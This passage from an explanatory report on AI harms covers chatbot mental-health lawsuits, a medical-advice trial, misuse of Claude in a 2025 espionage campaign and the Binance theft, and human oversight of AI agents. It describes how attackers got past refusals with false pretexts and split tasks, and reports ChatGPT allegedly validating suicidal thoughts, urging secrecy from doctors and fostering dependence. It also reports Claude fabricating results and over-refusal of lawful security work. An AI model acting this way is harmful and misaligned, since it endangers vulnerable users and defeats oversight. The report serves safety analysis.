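Long conversations also give a chatbot more chances to fail. If every answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 1% in ten answers and 39% in 500, even if the safeguards do not weaken. Some users exchange far more messages than that. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* mentions Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who took her own life in early 2025. Her mother later found nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT. Their length alone does not show whether the chatbot played any part in her death.

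OpenAI has since reported progress in its own tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to go wrong. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which give the model context it might otherwise miss. With this context, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, did 39% better at responding safely in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% better in cases where someone might harm others. These two improvement figures do not show how many unsafe answers remained.

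### A trial of medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial that tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

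The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person judged up to two scenarios.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a chatbot chose the best response about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

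Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations.

Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones.

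The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Users often ignored a correct suggestion, so most of this was not over-reliance on their part. But a developer or health service that offered a model to patients because of its exam results would be over-relying on the model. The models usually passed medical exam questions on the same conditions, yet in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Tests in which a second language model played the patient also produced better results than real people got, and predicted real people's results poorly. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before release, much as Morey, Rayo and Woods do for hospital AI.

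The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. A newer model may ask better questions about symptoms, which would address one of the main problems, but the researchers were unsure whether better models would produce better results when people use them. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms. Someone who is really ill has more reason to describe everything, but may also be frightened or confused.

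### The lawsuits

In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, and cite chat logs in which they say it validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and from unauthorized or unforeseeable use. "Misuse" here does not imply that he meant to harm anyone else.

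Whether OpenAI could have foreseen such use may matter a good deal. In its August 2025 statement, the company said it had "learned over time" that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which suggests it knew of the problem before then. The statement does not show when OpenAI learned this or whether the problem affected Adam's conversations.

A San Francisco court is handling the Raine case together with similar ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the lawyers' request to combine the cases described eight, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

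Other suits make different allegations:

- **Delusion.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let the case continue in April 2026. The judge decided only that it could run alongside a separate suit for the mother's estate, and made no finding about what caused the deaths.
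- **Drug use.** Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but began to do so after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026).
- **Medication.** Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes her parents' claim that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine and urged her not to tell her doctors.

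OpenAI called both the Nelson and Wan cases heartbreaking and said the versions involved are no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after Wan reportedly died. OpenAI's reply is relevant to the risk users face now, but not to whether the older versions were safe enough to release.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI presented its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. The states also allege that safety testing was inadequate, that some safeguards are easy to get around and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The eight states have the same lawyers,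 and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states suing OpenAI want changes to how ChatGPT deals with young people, along with penalties, damages and some of the company's profits. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports OpenAI's reply that it has built protections for children, keeps improving them, and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. The events in the complaints may all predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The states respond that it is far from clear that this version is less dangerous.

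National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) sets out two basic legal questions that courts also have to settle, whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is constitutionally protected speech. Product liability law covers products but not services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". In a case against another chatbot company, Character AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech, but other courts may disagree.

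### How common the harm is

The lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots harm people. They cover only cases in which someone found the conversations and decided to sue, and ChatGPT may not have caused the harm in every one.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion a week in September 2026. If the shares have not changed, about 1.5 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change substantially because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

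Most of these people might have been suicidal without using a chatbot. Among a billion users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot answers, and some of them will have mentioned suicide beforehand. But so many people are at risk that even a small failure rate matters. If 1% of 1.5 million people a week got a harmful answer, that would be 15,000 people.

Someone may also admit to being suicidal only to a chatbot. Rottenberg's therapist did not know that Rottenberg was suicidal. An answer that persuades such a person to seek help could save a life, but it would not lead to a lawsuit.

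Evidence of other benefits is mostly usage figures. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Laura Zimmerman of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, told Arab News that ChatGPT can do a student's homework in seconds and that OpenAI may not know which users are teenagers.

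The figures also measure only use, and the medical trial shows that use does not always bring benefit. OpenAI reports promising early gains in students' performance from tools such as Study Mode, which guides them through a problem step by step.

### Protections added since 2025

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can receive an alert when a conversation suggests serious danger. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages from their activity and conversation topics, and in May it let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. This version limits harmful content and is not supposed to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

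OpenAI retrained its models with advice from more than 170 clinicians. In its October 2025 test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers met the company's standard, compared with 27% for the August version. On suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so failures in ordinary use should be much rarer.

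Millions of people were already using the model that scored 27%. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests only after this work. As with sycophancy, users had already encountered these problems when OpenAI began testing for them before release.

Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers about psychosis and similar problems, and 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm. They agreed on which answers were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

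An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens was less favourable. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of its mental health prompts called for a crisis response. Engadget gives the results:

| ChatGPT's answer | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline number | 33% | 23% |
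| Mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Advised involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a ten-point fall with this many prompts, but other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks could have contributed. Some answers did improve. ChatGPT recognised signs of physical danger in a simulated teenager with an eating disorder, and advised telling her mother and seeing a doctor. It also reliably refused sexual role-play. But it still wrote like a friend. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that when a tester mentioned that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, its reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me."

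The sharpest dispute is about the parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations, so the institute suspects they depend on an account's history. OpenAI told Marketplace that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, which can take several hours (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Both explanations fit the results, since the older accounts had probably been linked for longer. Testing new accounts a day after linking them would help show which is right.

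OpenAI's objection does not apply to the hotline figures or to the finding about age estimates. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13. The institute gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation but says it has full control over its findings.

Unreliable alerts could do harm if parents count on them and watch their child less closely, a form of automation complacency. In one of the October lawsuits, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026, and that they received no warning. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. OpenAI had introduced parental alerts and age estimates by the time he died, but the alerts go only to parents who have linked their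 accounts.

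## Deliberate misuse: attackers who get past safeguards

Attackers look for the conditions that make a system fail, whereas in an accident the system meets them by chance. A weakness that testing rarely exposes can therefore still cause great harm through deliberate misuse. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, after claiming that the work was security testing. In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. AI companies now combine several kinds of safeguard against misuse, but these also block some legitimate work.

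### How repeated attempts add up

A thief who knew that the bookkeeper's assistant confuses suppliers with similar names could register a company with a name like a real supplier's and send invoices from it. If the assistant mistakenly paid one in five of these invoices and its errors were independent, a thief who sent ten would have an 89% chance of being paid at least once.

An attacker who doesn't know of a weakness can search for one. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

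Real attempts are seldom independent. If a model always refuses a certain request, sending it 200 times achieves nothing, and slight rewordings may achieve little more. But attackers learn from refusals. If learning raised the chance of success from 1% to 3% per attempt after the first 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be above 99%. The provider can also react, for instance by closing the account after 20 attempts. With a constant 1% chance per attempt, that would cut the chance of at least one success to 18%.

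Protos' *Scammers using AI tools to steal crypto via deepfakes and wallet drainers* reports on a 2025 contest that AISI and several AI companies sponsored. Hackers competed for $170,000 by trying to make dozens of AI agents break their rules. They made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts, feeding the agents text meant to make them act against their instructions. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. Against the most resistant model, 1.5% succeeded. At that rate, 46 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

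Those figures are averages over strong and weak attempts against 2025 models, so they don't give the odds for a particular attacker today. They also cover outsiders tricking agents, which is a different problem from a user asking a model to help with a crime.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Its targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had broken into a few of them.

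People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including searching the victims' systems and sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

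Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second. It could not see anything the group did without Claude, so the AI's share of the whole operation may have been smaller.

Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked acceptable on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. Monitoring cut the campaign short, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

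Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But they are a poor safeguard, since a failed login does an attacker little harm and the obstacle will shrink as models become more accurate.

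### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean hacking group. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

Binance traced the attack to June, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). An engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered installer while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the login details, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.

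In September they posed as executives of a company that was hiring. A second engineer downloaded their programming assignment, which infected a work computer. On October 20 the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One of those machines had permission to deploy software, and nine days later the attackers used that permission to run the program that sent out the money.

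The engineer in June was only trying to install a tool for vibe coding, which means programming by telling an AI what to write, and the attackers later got in through the fake job interview. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, therefore overstates the connection between vibe coding and the hack.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. The other steps used older methods, such as a fake recruiter and stolen login details, and Segal says none of them "required a model". The attackers may still have used AI themselves. The interviewer won the engineer's trust with a social media account full of personal photos and videos, and Landymore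 speculates that AI may have produced them.

It is also uncertain how much the internal tool mattered. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out that Binance's initial report did not explain which of the tool's functions the attackers had abused. The tool had dangerous permissions if it could run commands on colleagues' computers, but if it only helped the attackers find colleagues or send them files, an ordinary email account might have worked just as well.

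In either case, a model's refusals might not have helped, because the requests would have come from a real employee's computer. In Computer Weekly's *ESET*, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET recommends that companies limit what AI agents can access, as they do with employees. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls after the theft, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

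Segal's main advice has little to do with AI. Engineers should run a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer they can delete afterwards. Employers should also promise not to punish people who report that a job interview went wrong. Without that promise, an engineer who becomes suspicious has a reason to keep quiet, though Segal does not know whether this happened at Binance.

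Binance had blocked 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If each of 58 attacks independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 44% chance that at least one succeeded. But the attacks were not independent, because information from the June intrusion, which Binance had contained, still helped the attackers later.

One of Binance's safeguards slowed its response. Several parties share control of its wallets so that a thief can't empty them with a single stolen key. But the attackers had set up permissions on the blockchain that kept working after Binance stopped withdrawals, and no single key could cancel them quickly. Binance finished cancelling them about four hours after the transfers began, according to Mynavi News' timeline. It froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover customers' losses itself.

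### Four layers of safeguards

AI providers have four main kinds of safeguard against misuse, and each can miss something:

| Safeguard | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | The model declines requests that appear harmful | A harmful request with a plausible false reason |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Separate software checks requests and answers and blocks prohibited ones | A harmful project in pieces that look harmless |
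| Account monitoring | Software and investigators look for suspicious patterns across many requests | An attack that is over before anyone notices, or that uses many accounts |
| Limits on access | The provider reserves some models or functions for customers it has checked | An attacker using an approved customer's stolen login |

Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, only 1% of harmful requests get through. If the same false story works against both, nearly 10% get through. A second layer therefore helps most when it uses different information from the first. In the espionage campaign, for example, the tasks looked legitimate individually but not when viewed together.

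However, monitoring has to look for the right pattern. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The score was based on the user's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The espionage group scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk users had each used about as many hacking techniques as the group's 30. It stood out because it had linked the stages of an attack so that Claude could carry them out with little human help. Anthropic has since begun adapting its detection systems to look for this.

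It has also added filters to its most capable models that immediately block prohibited requests, such as requests to develop ransomware. These filters can prevent harm that monitoring would detect only afterwards, but they have less context than monitoring does.

Stolen access weakens both monitoring and access limits. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the criminals' own accounts would not have stopped this, and the company's normal activity may have made theirs harder to notice.

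Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, in that period. This may be because their stronger safeguards work, because attackers preferred models that were easier to use for crime, or because Anthropic did not detect the activity.

### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Defenders and attackers often need the same help. A company that wants to fix a flaw may first have to show how someone could exploit it. In a Slovenian opinion column from August 2026, *Ali regulacija umetne inteligence bolj kot uporabnikom služi hekerjem?*, a penetration tester, whom clients pay to simulate attacks on their systems, complains that AI tools stop halfway through this lawful work because a request sounds dangerous. The columnist argues that these refusals hinder honest users, while criminals get around them by switching to another model or splitting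 their requests into smaller pieces.

One tester's experience is not enough to establish how often this happens. Filters for rare attackers, like alarms for rare faults, can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. If one in 1,000 cybersecurity requests came from an attacker, a filter that blocked 90% of attackers' requests and 2% of everyone else's would block about 22 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Whether blocking them is worthwhile depends on how much harm the malicious requests could do and how easily the attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

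Delaying defensive work can also be dangerous. The column puts the average time to fix a known critical flaw at 74 days, whereas attackers can act within hours. But it goes too far in claiming that safeguards did not delay the espionage group for even a moment. The safeguards failed to keep the group out, but monitoring led Anthropic to ban the group's accounts.

Anthropic's main answer is a verification programme that lets security professionals continue with work its filters might otherwise block. This addresses a weakness the espionage group exploited, because Anthropic can check who customers are instead of relying on what they tell the model. The programme helps independent researchers less if they can't easily prove what they do, and an attacker with a stolen login would still get in.

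### Whether misuse reports show added danger

Sceptics question what these cases prove. The National (2026) quotes a social media user's complaint that outsiders can't verify the claims in Anthropic's September report. Anscombe argues that criminals have little need for autonomous AI because so many organisations leave easy ways in. He accepts that criminals use AI for routine work such as writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, Lawson (2026) criticises commentators who use reports of cyberattacks to spread fear. His example is a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus that listed several recent reports, including one about AI agents accessing bank accounts, though an agent that logs in to an account may be working for the account's owner.

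Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models. Stories of powerful misuse can advertise a model's abilities, though they also embarrass the company that failed to prevent it. The espionage report is more credible because it discloses that Claude made false claims, which hardly flatters Anthropic. In one case from the September report, suspected Russian spies attacked hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but not necessarily its account of how much the AI contributed.

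Anscombe's point about easy targets explains why many criminals may not bother with autonomous attacks, but AI could still let them attack more of those targets at once. In another case from the September report, criminals stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The hardest question is what the attackers would have achieved without AI. A state-sponsored group already has skilled hackers, so using Claude might have saved it labour without leading to many more break-ins. Less skilled attackers are a better test of how much danger AI adds. Anthropic reports that individuals have attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed several skilled people a year earlier, but that estimate is its investigators' judgement, made without a comparison group.

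Anthropic's figures also cannot show how common misuse is. The company describes the September cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and could not count attackers whom Anthropic never caught.

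## When human oversight catches errors and when it does not

Human oversight means that a person can watch, question, stop or reverse what an AI system does. Most of the systems in the earlier cases had some form of it, and it often failed. In one large test, people asked to approve an AI agent's commands stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Reviewers may do better if they form their own view first, practise on deliberate failures or check only the cases most likely to be wrong. The European Union will require human oversight of high-risk AI from December 2027, but critics argue that such rules can make poor systems look acceptable.

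### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough. That person must understand when to act and have enough control to change the outcome. In practice, this comes down to five conditions, and the earlier cases lacked at least one of them:

| What a reviewer needs | Where it was missing |
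|---|---|
| Competence | Patriot crews had never learned that the system misclassified aircraft. Nursing students could not tell good predictions from bad ones, and chatbot users could not pick out the right diagnosis |
| Time | The Ford driver in Philadelphia had about five seconds. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's agents got requests faster than they could answer |
| Independent information | The main targeting database for the Minab strike did not contain an analyst's note about the changes at the site |
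| Authority and means to stop the system | OpenAI released its ChatGPT update despite its testers' unease. Railway deleted PocketOS's data without asking anyone, and Binance could not quickly cancel the thieves' permissions |
| No penalty for stopping it | Binance's engineers may have feared punishment if they reported a suspicious job interview |

The evidence on penalties is the weakest, because nobody has shown that fear of punishment caused any of these failures. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) describes how it could. Social workers get blamed if they overrule a risk score and a tragedy follows, or if they accept a score that is discriminatory. If they expect blame either way, they have little reason to do the extra work of disagreeing.

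Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation. Following a procedure did not protect them as well. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag, possibly because each member assumed somebody else had checked. An employer can hold one named person responsible for checking carefully without punishing them for stopping a system unnecessarily.

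Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a correct decision. The remote agent in Austin could have kept the Waymo car waiting but gave the wrong answer.

People who review outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern across them, as happened with ETS's English test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of review from oversight of a system's results over days or weeks.

### How lost attention multiplies errors

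Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors misses 10. If she comes to trust the system and catches only 30%, she misses 70. Seven times as many errors get through, although the AI is as accurate as before.

A more accurate AI system can lead to more errors overall if its reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose a developer halves the system's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and the reviewer relaxes in response and catches 30% of errors instead of 90%. The final error rate then rises from 0.1% to 0.35%. To keep it at 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the system's error rate to one-seventh of the original 1%.

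Reviewers also introduce errors by overturning correct decisions, so they can make an accurate system worse even while catching most of its mistakes. If the attentive reviewer overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 errors, more than the 90 she removes.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

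The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, so it provides little evidence about current models. It also measures average performance, whereas oversight is often meant to prevent a rare disaster. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance might still be worth having if she reliably stops the worst errors.

Newer trials confirm that AI can help people. In one that Stein cites, GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy in judging chest pain cases from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. But a gain over unaided doctors does not show that doctors improve on the AI's own answers. That requires a comparison with the AI alone, which a 2026 experiment on agents provides.

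### Why plausible errors get through

A reviewer's catch rate depends on which errors there are to find. Suppose that 80 out of 100 errors are obvious, such as an invoice for a negative amount, and 20 are plausible, such as a payment to a company whose name is similar to the intended recipient's. A reviewer who catches 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the plausible ones catches 82 of the 100.

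The developer then fixes all the obvious errors. The reviewer is as careful as before, but her catch rate falls from 82% to 30% because only the plausible errors remain. An organisation that still assumed the 82% rate would expect her to miss about four of these 20 errors, but she misses 14.

Tests of human reviewers often contain mostly obvious errors because those are easier to invent and score. They also tend to contain many errors, which keeps reviewers alert. At work, errors may appear in one in a hundred cases or fewer, and people are worse at spotting rare things, as the hazard experiment cited in the Ford investigation showed.

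People who review AI agents' work often rely on signs of quality that plausible but incorrect work can also show. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found an agent's unfamiliar code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, developers also tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the tests are incomplete or the agent departs from its plan.

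### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude's requests to run commands. That alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than individual commands.

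Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers did not know which behavior the study was measuring, and approving the request did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

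An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that it had allowed. Combining the testers' reviews with the automated check would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, or 943 of the 1,053 commands.

These figures also suggest that people and software miss some of the same errors. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed, possibly because some harmful commands lack obvious warning signs. Adding a person as a second safeguard would then help less than the person's overall catch rate suggests.

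Anthropic makes the automated check and published the results when it switched most of its users to the check. The testers had none of their own data at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and software that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, people would have to be several times more careful at work to match the check.

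Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The requests may also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and 31 involved uninformative requests. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script contains.

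People also approve requests just to get rid of them. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Choosing that option once can remove the reviewer from every later decision.

### How habits change with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

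Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. However, better code would have the same effect, since it deserves more approvals and gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. Counting the faults that reviewers let through would help separate the two explanations.

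Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But they also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

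Interrupting the AI is a reasonable way to correct slow, visible mistakes. Consistent with this, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. Interrupting would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its data in seconds to a single request. It also requires someone to be watching, and people use automatic approval partly so they can do something else.

Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep a project moving rather than growing trust. A tool that uses past approvals to decide which requests to stop showing could therefore permanently allow actions that a user approved only out of tiredness.

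### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-tested remedies change the order or number of decisions people make, while advice to be careful does little. Stein reports that automation bias appeared even in studies that told people the system was imperfect. In flight-simulator research, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not.

People agree with an AI's answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to prevent this in a study of 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it.

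Htin suggests that a judge could similarly write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a risk score, then reconcile the two if they disagree. This takes about as long as working without AI, so it suits a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones. It also requires someone who can do the task unaided, which is one reason the loss of skill found in some hospital research matters for oversight.

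**Forced pauses.** The waiting design in the same experiment gave people time to think, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who dislike a safeguard may look for ways around it. More time also does not guarantee more attention. In Yu's study, the median time before reviewers responded rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the submissions were waiting in a queue.

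Kasneci and Kasneci propose that reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. This takes more thought than clicking a button, but a reviewer could paste in the AI's reasoning instead, leaving a record of a review that never took place.

A system that flags its uncertain answers could help people catch errors if most of its errors are among those answers. People would check unflagged errors even less than before. They may also misjudge a case that the system was right to flag, as happened in Austin.

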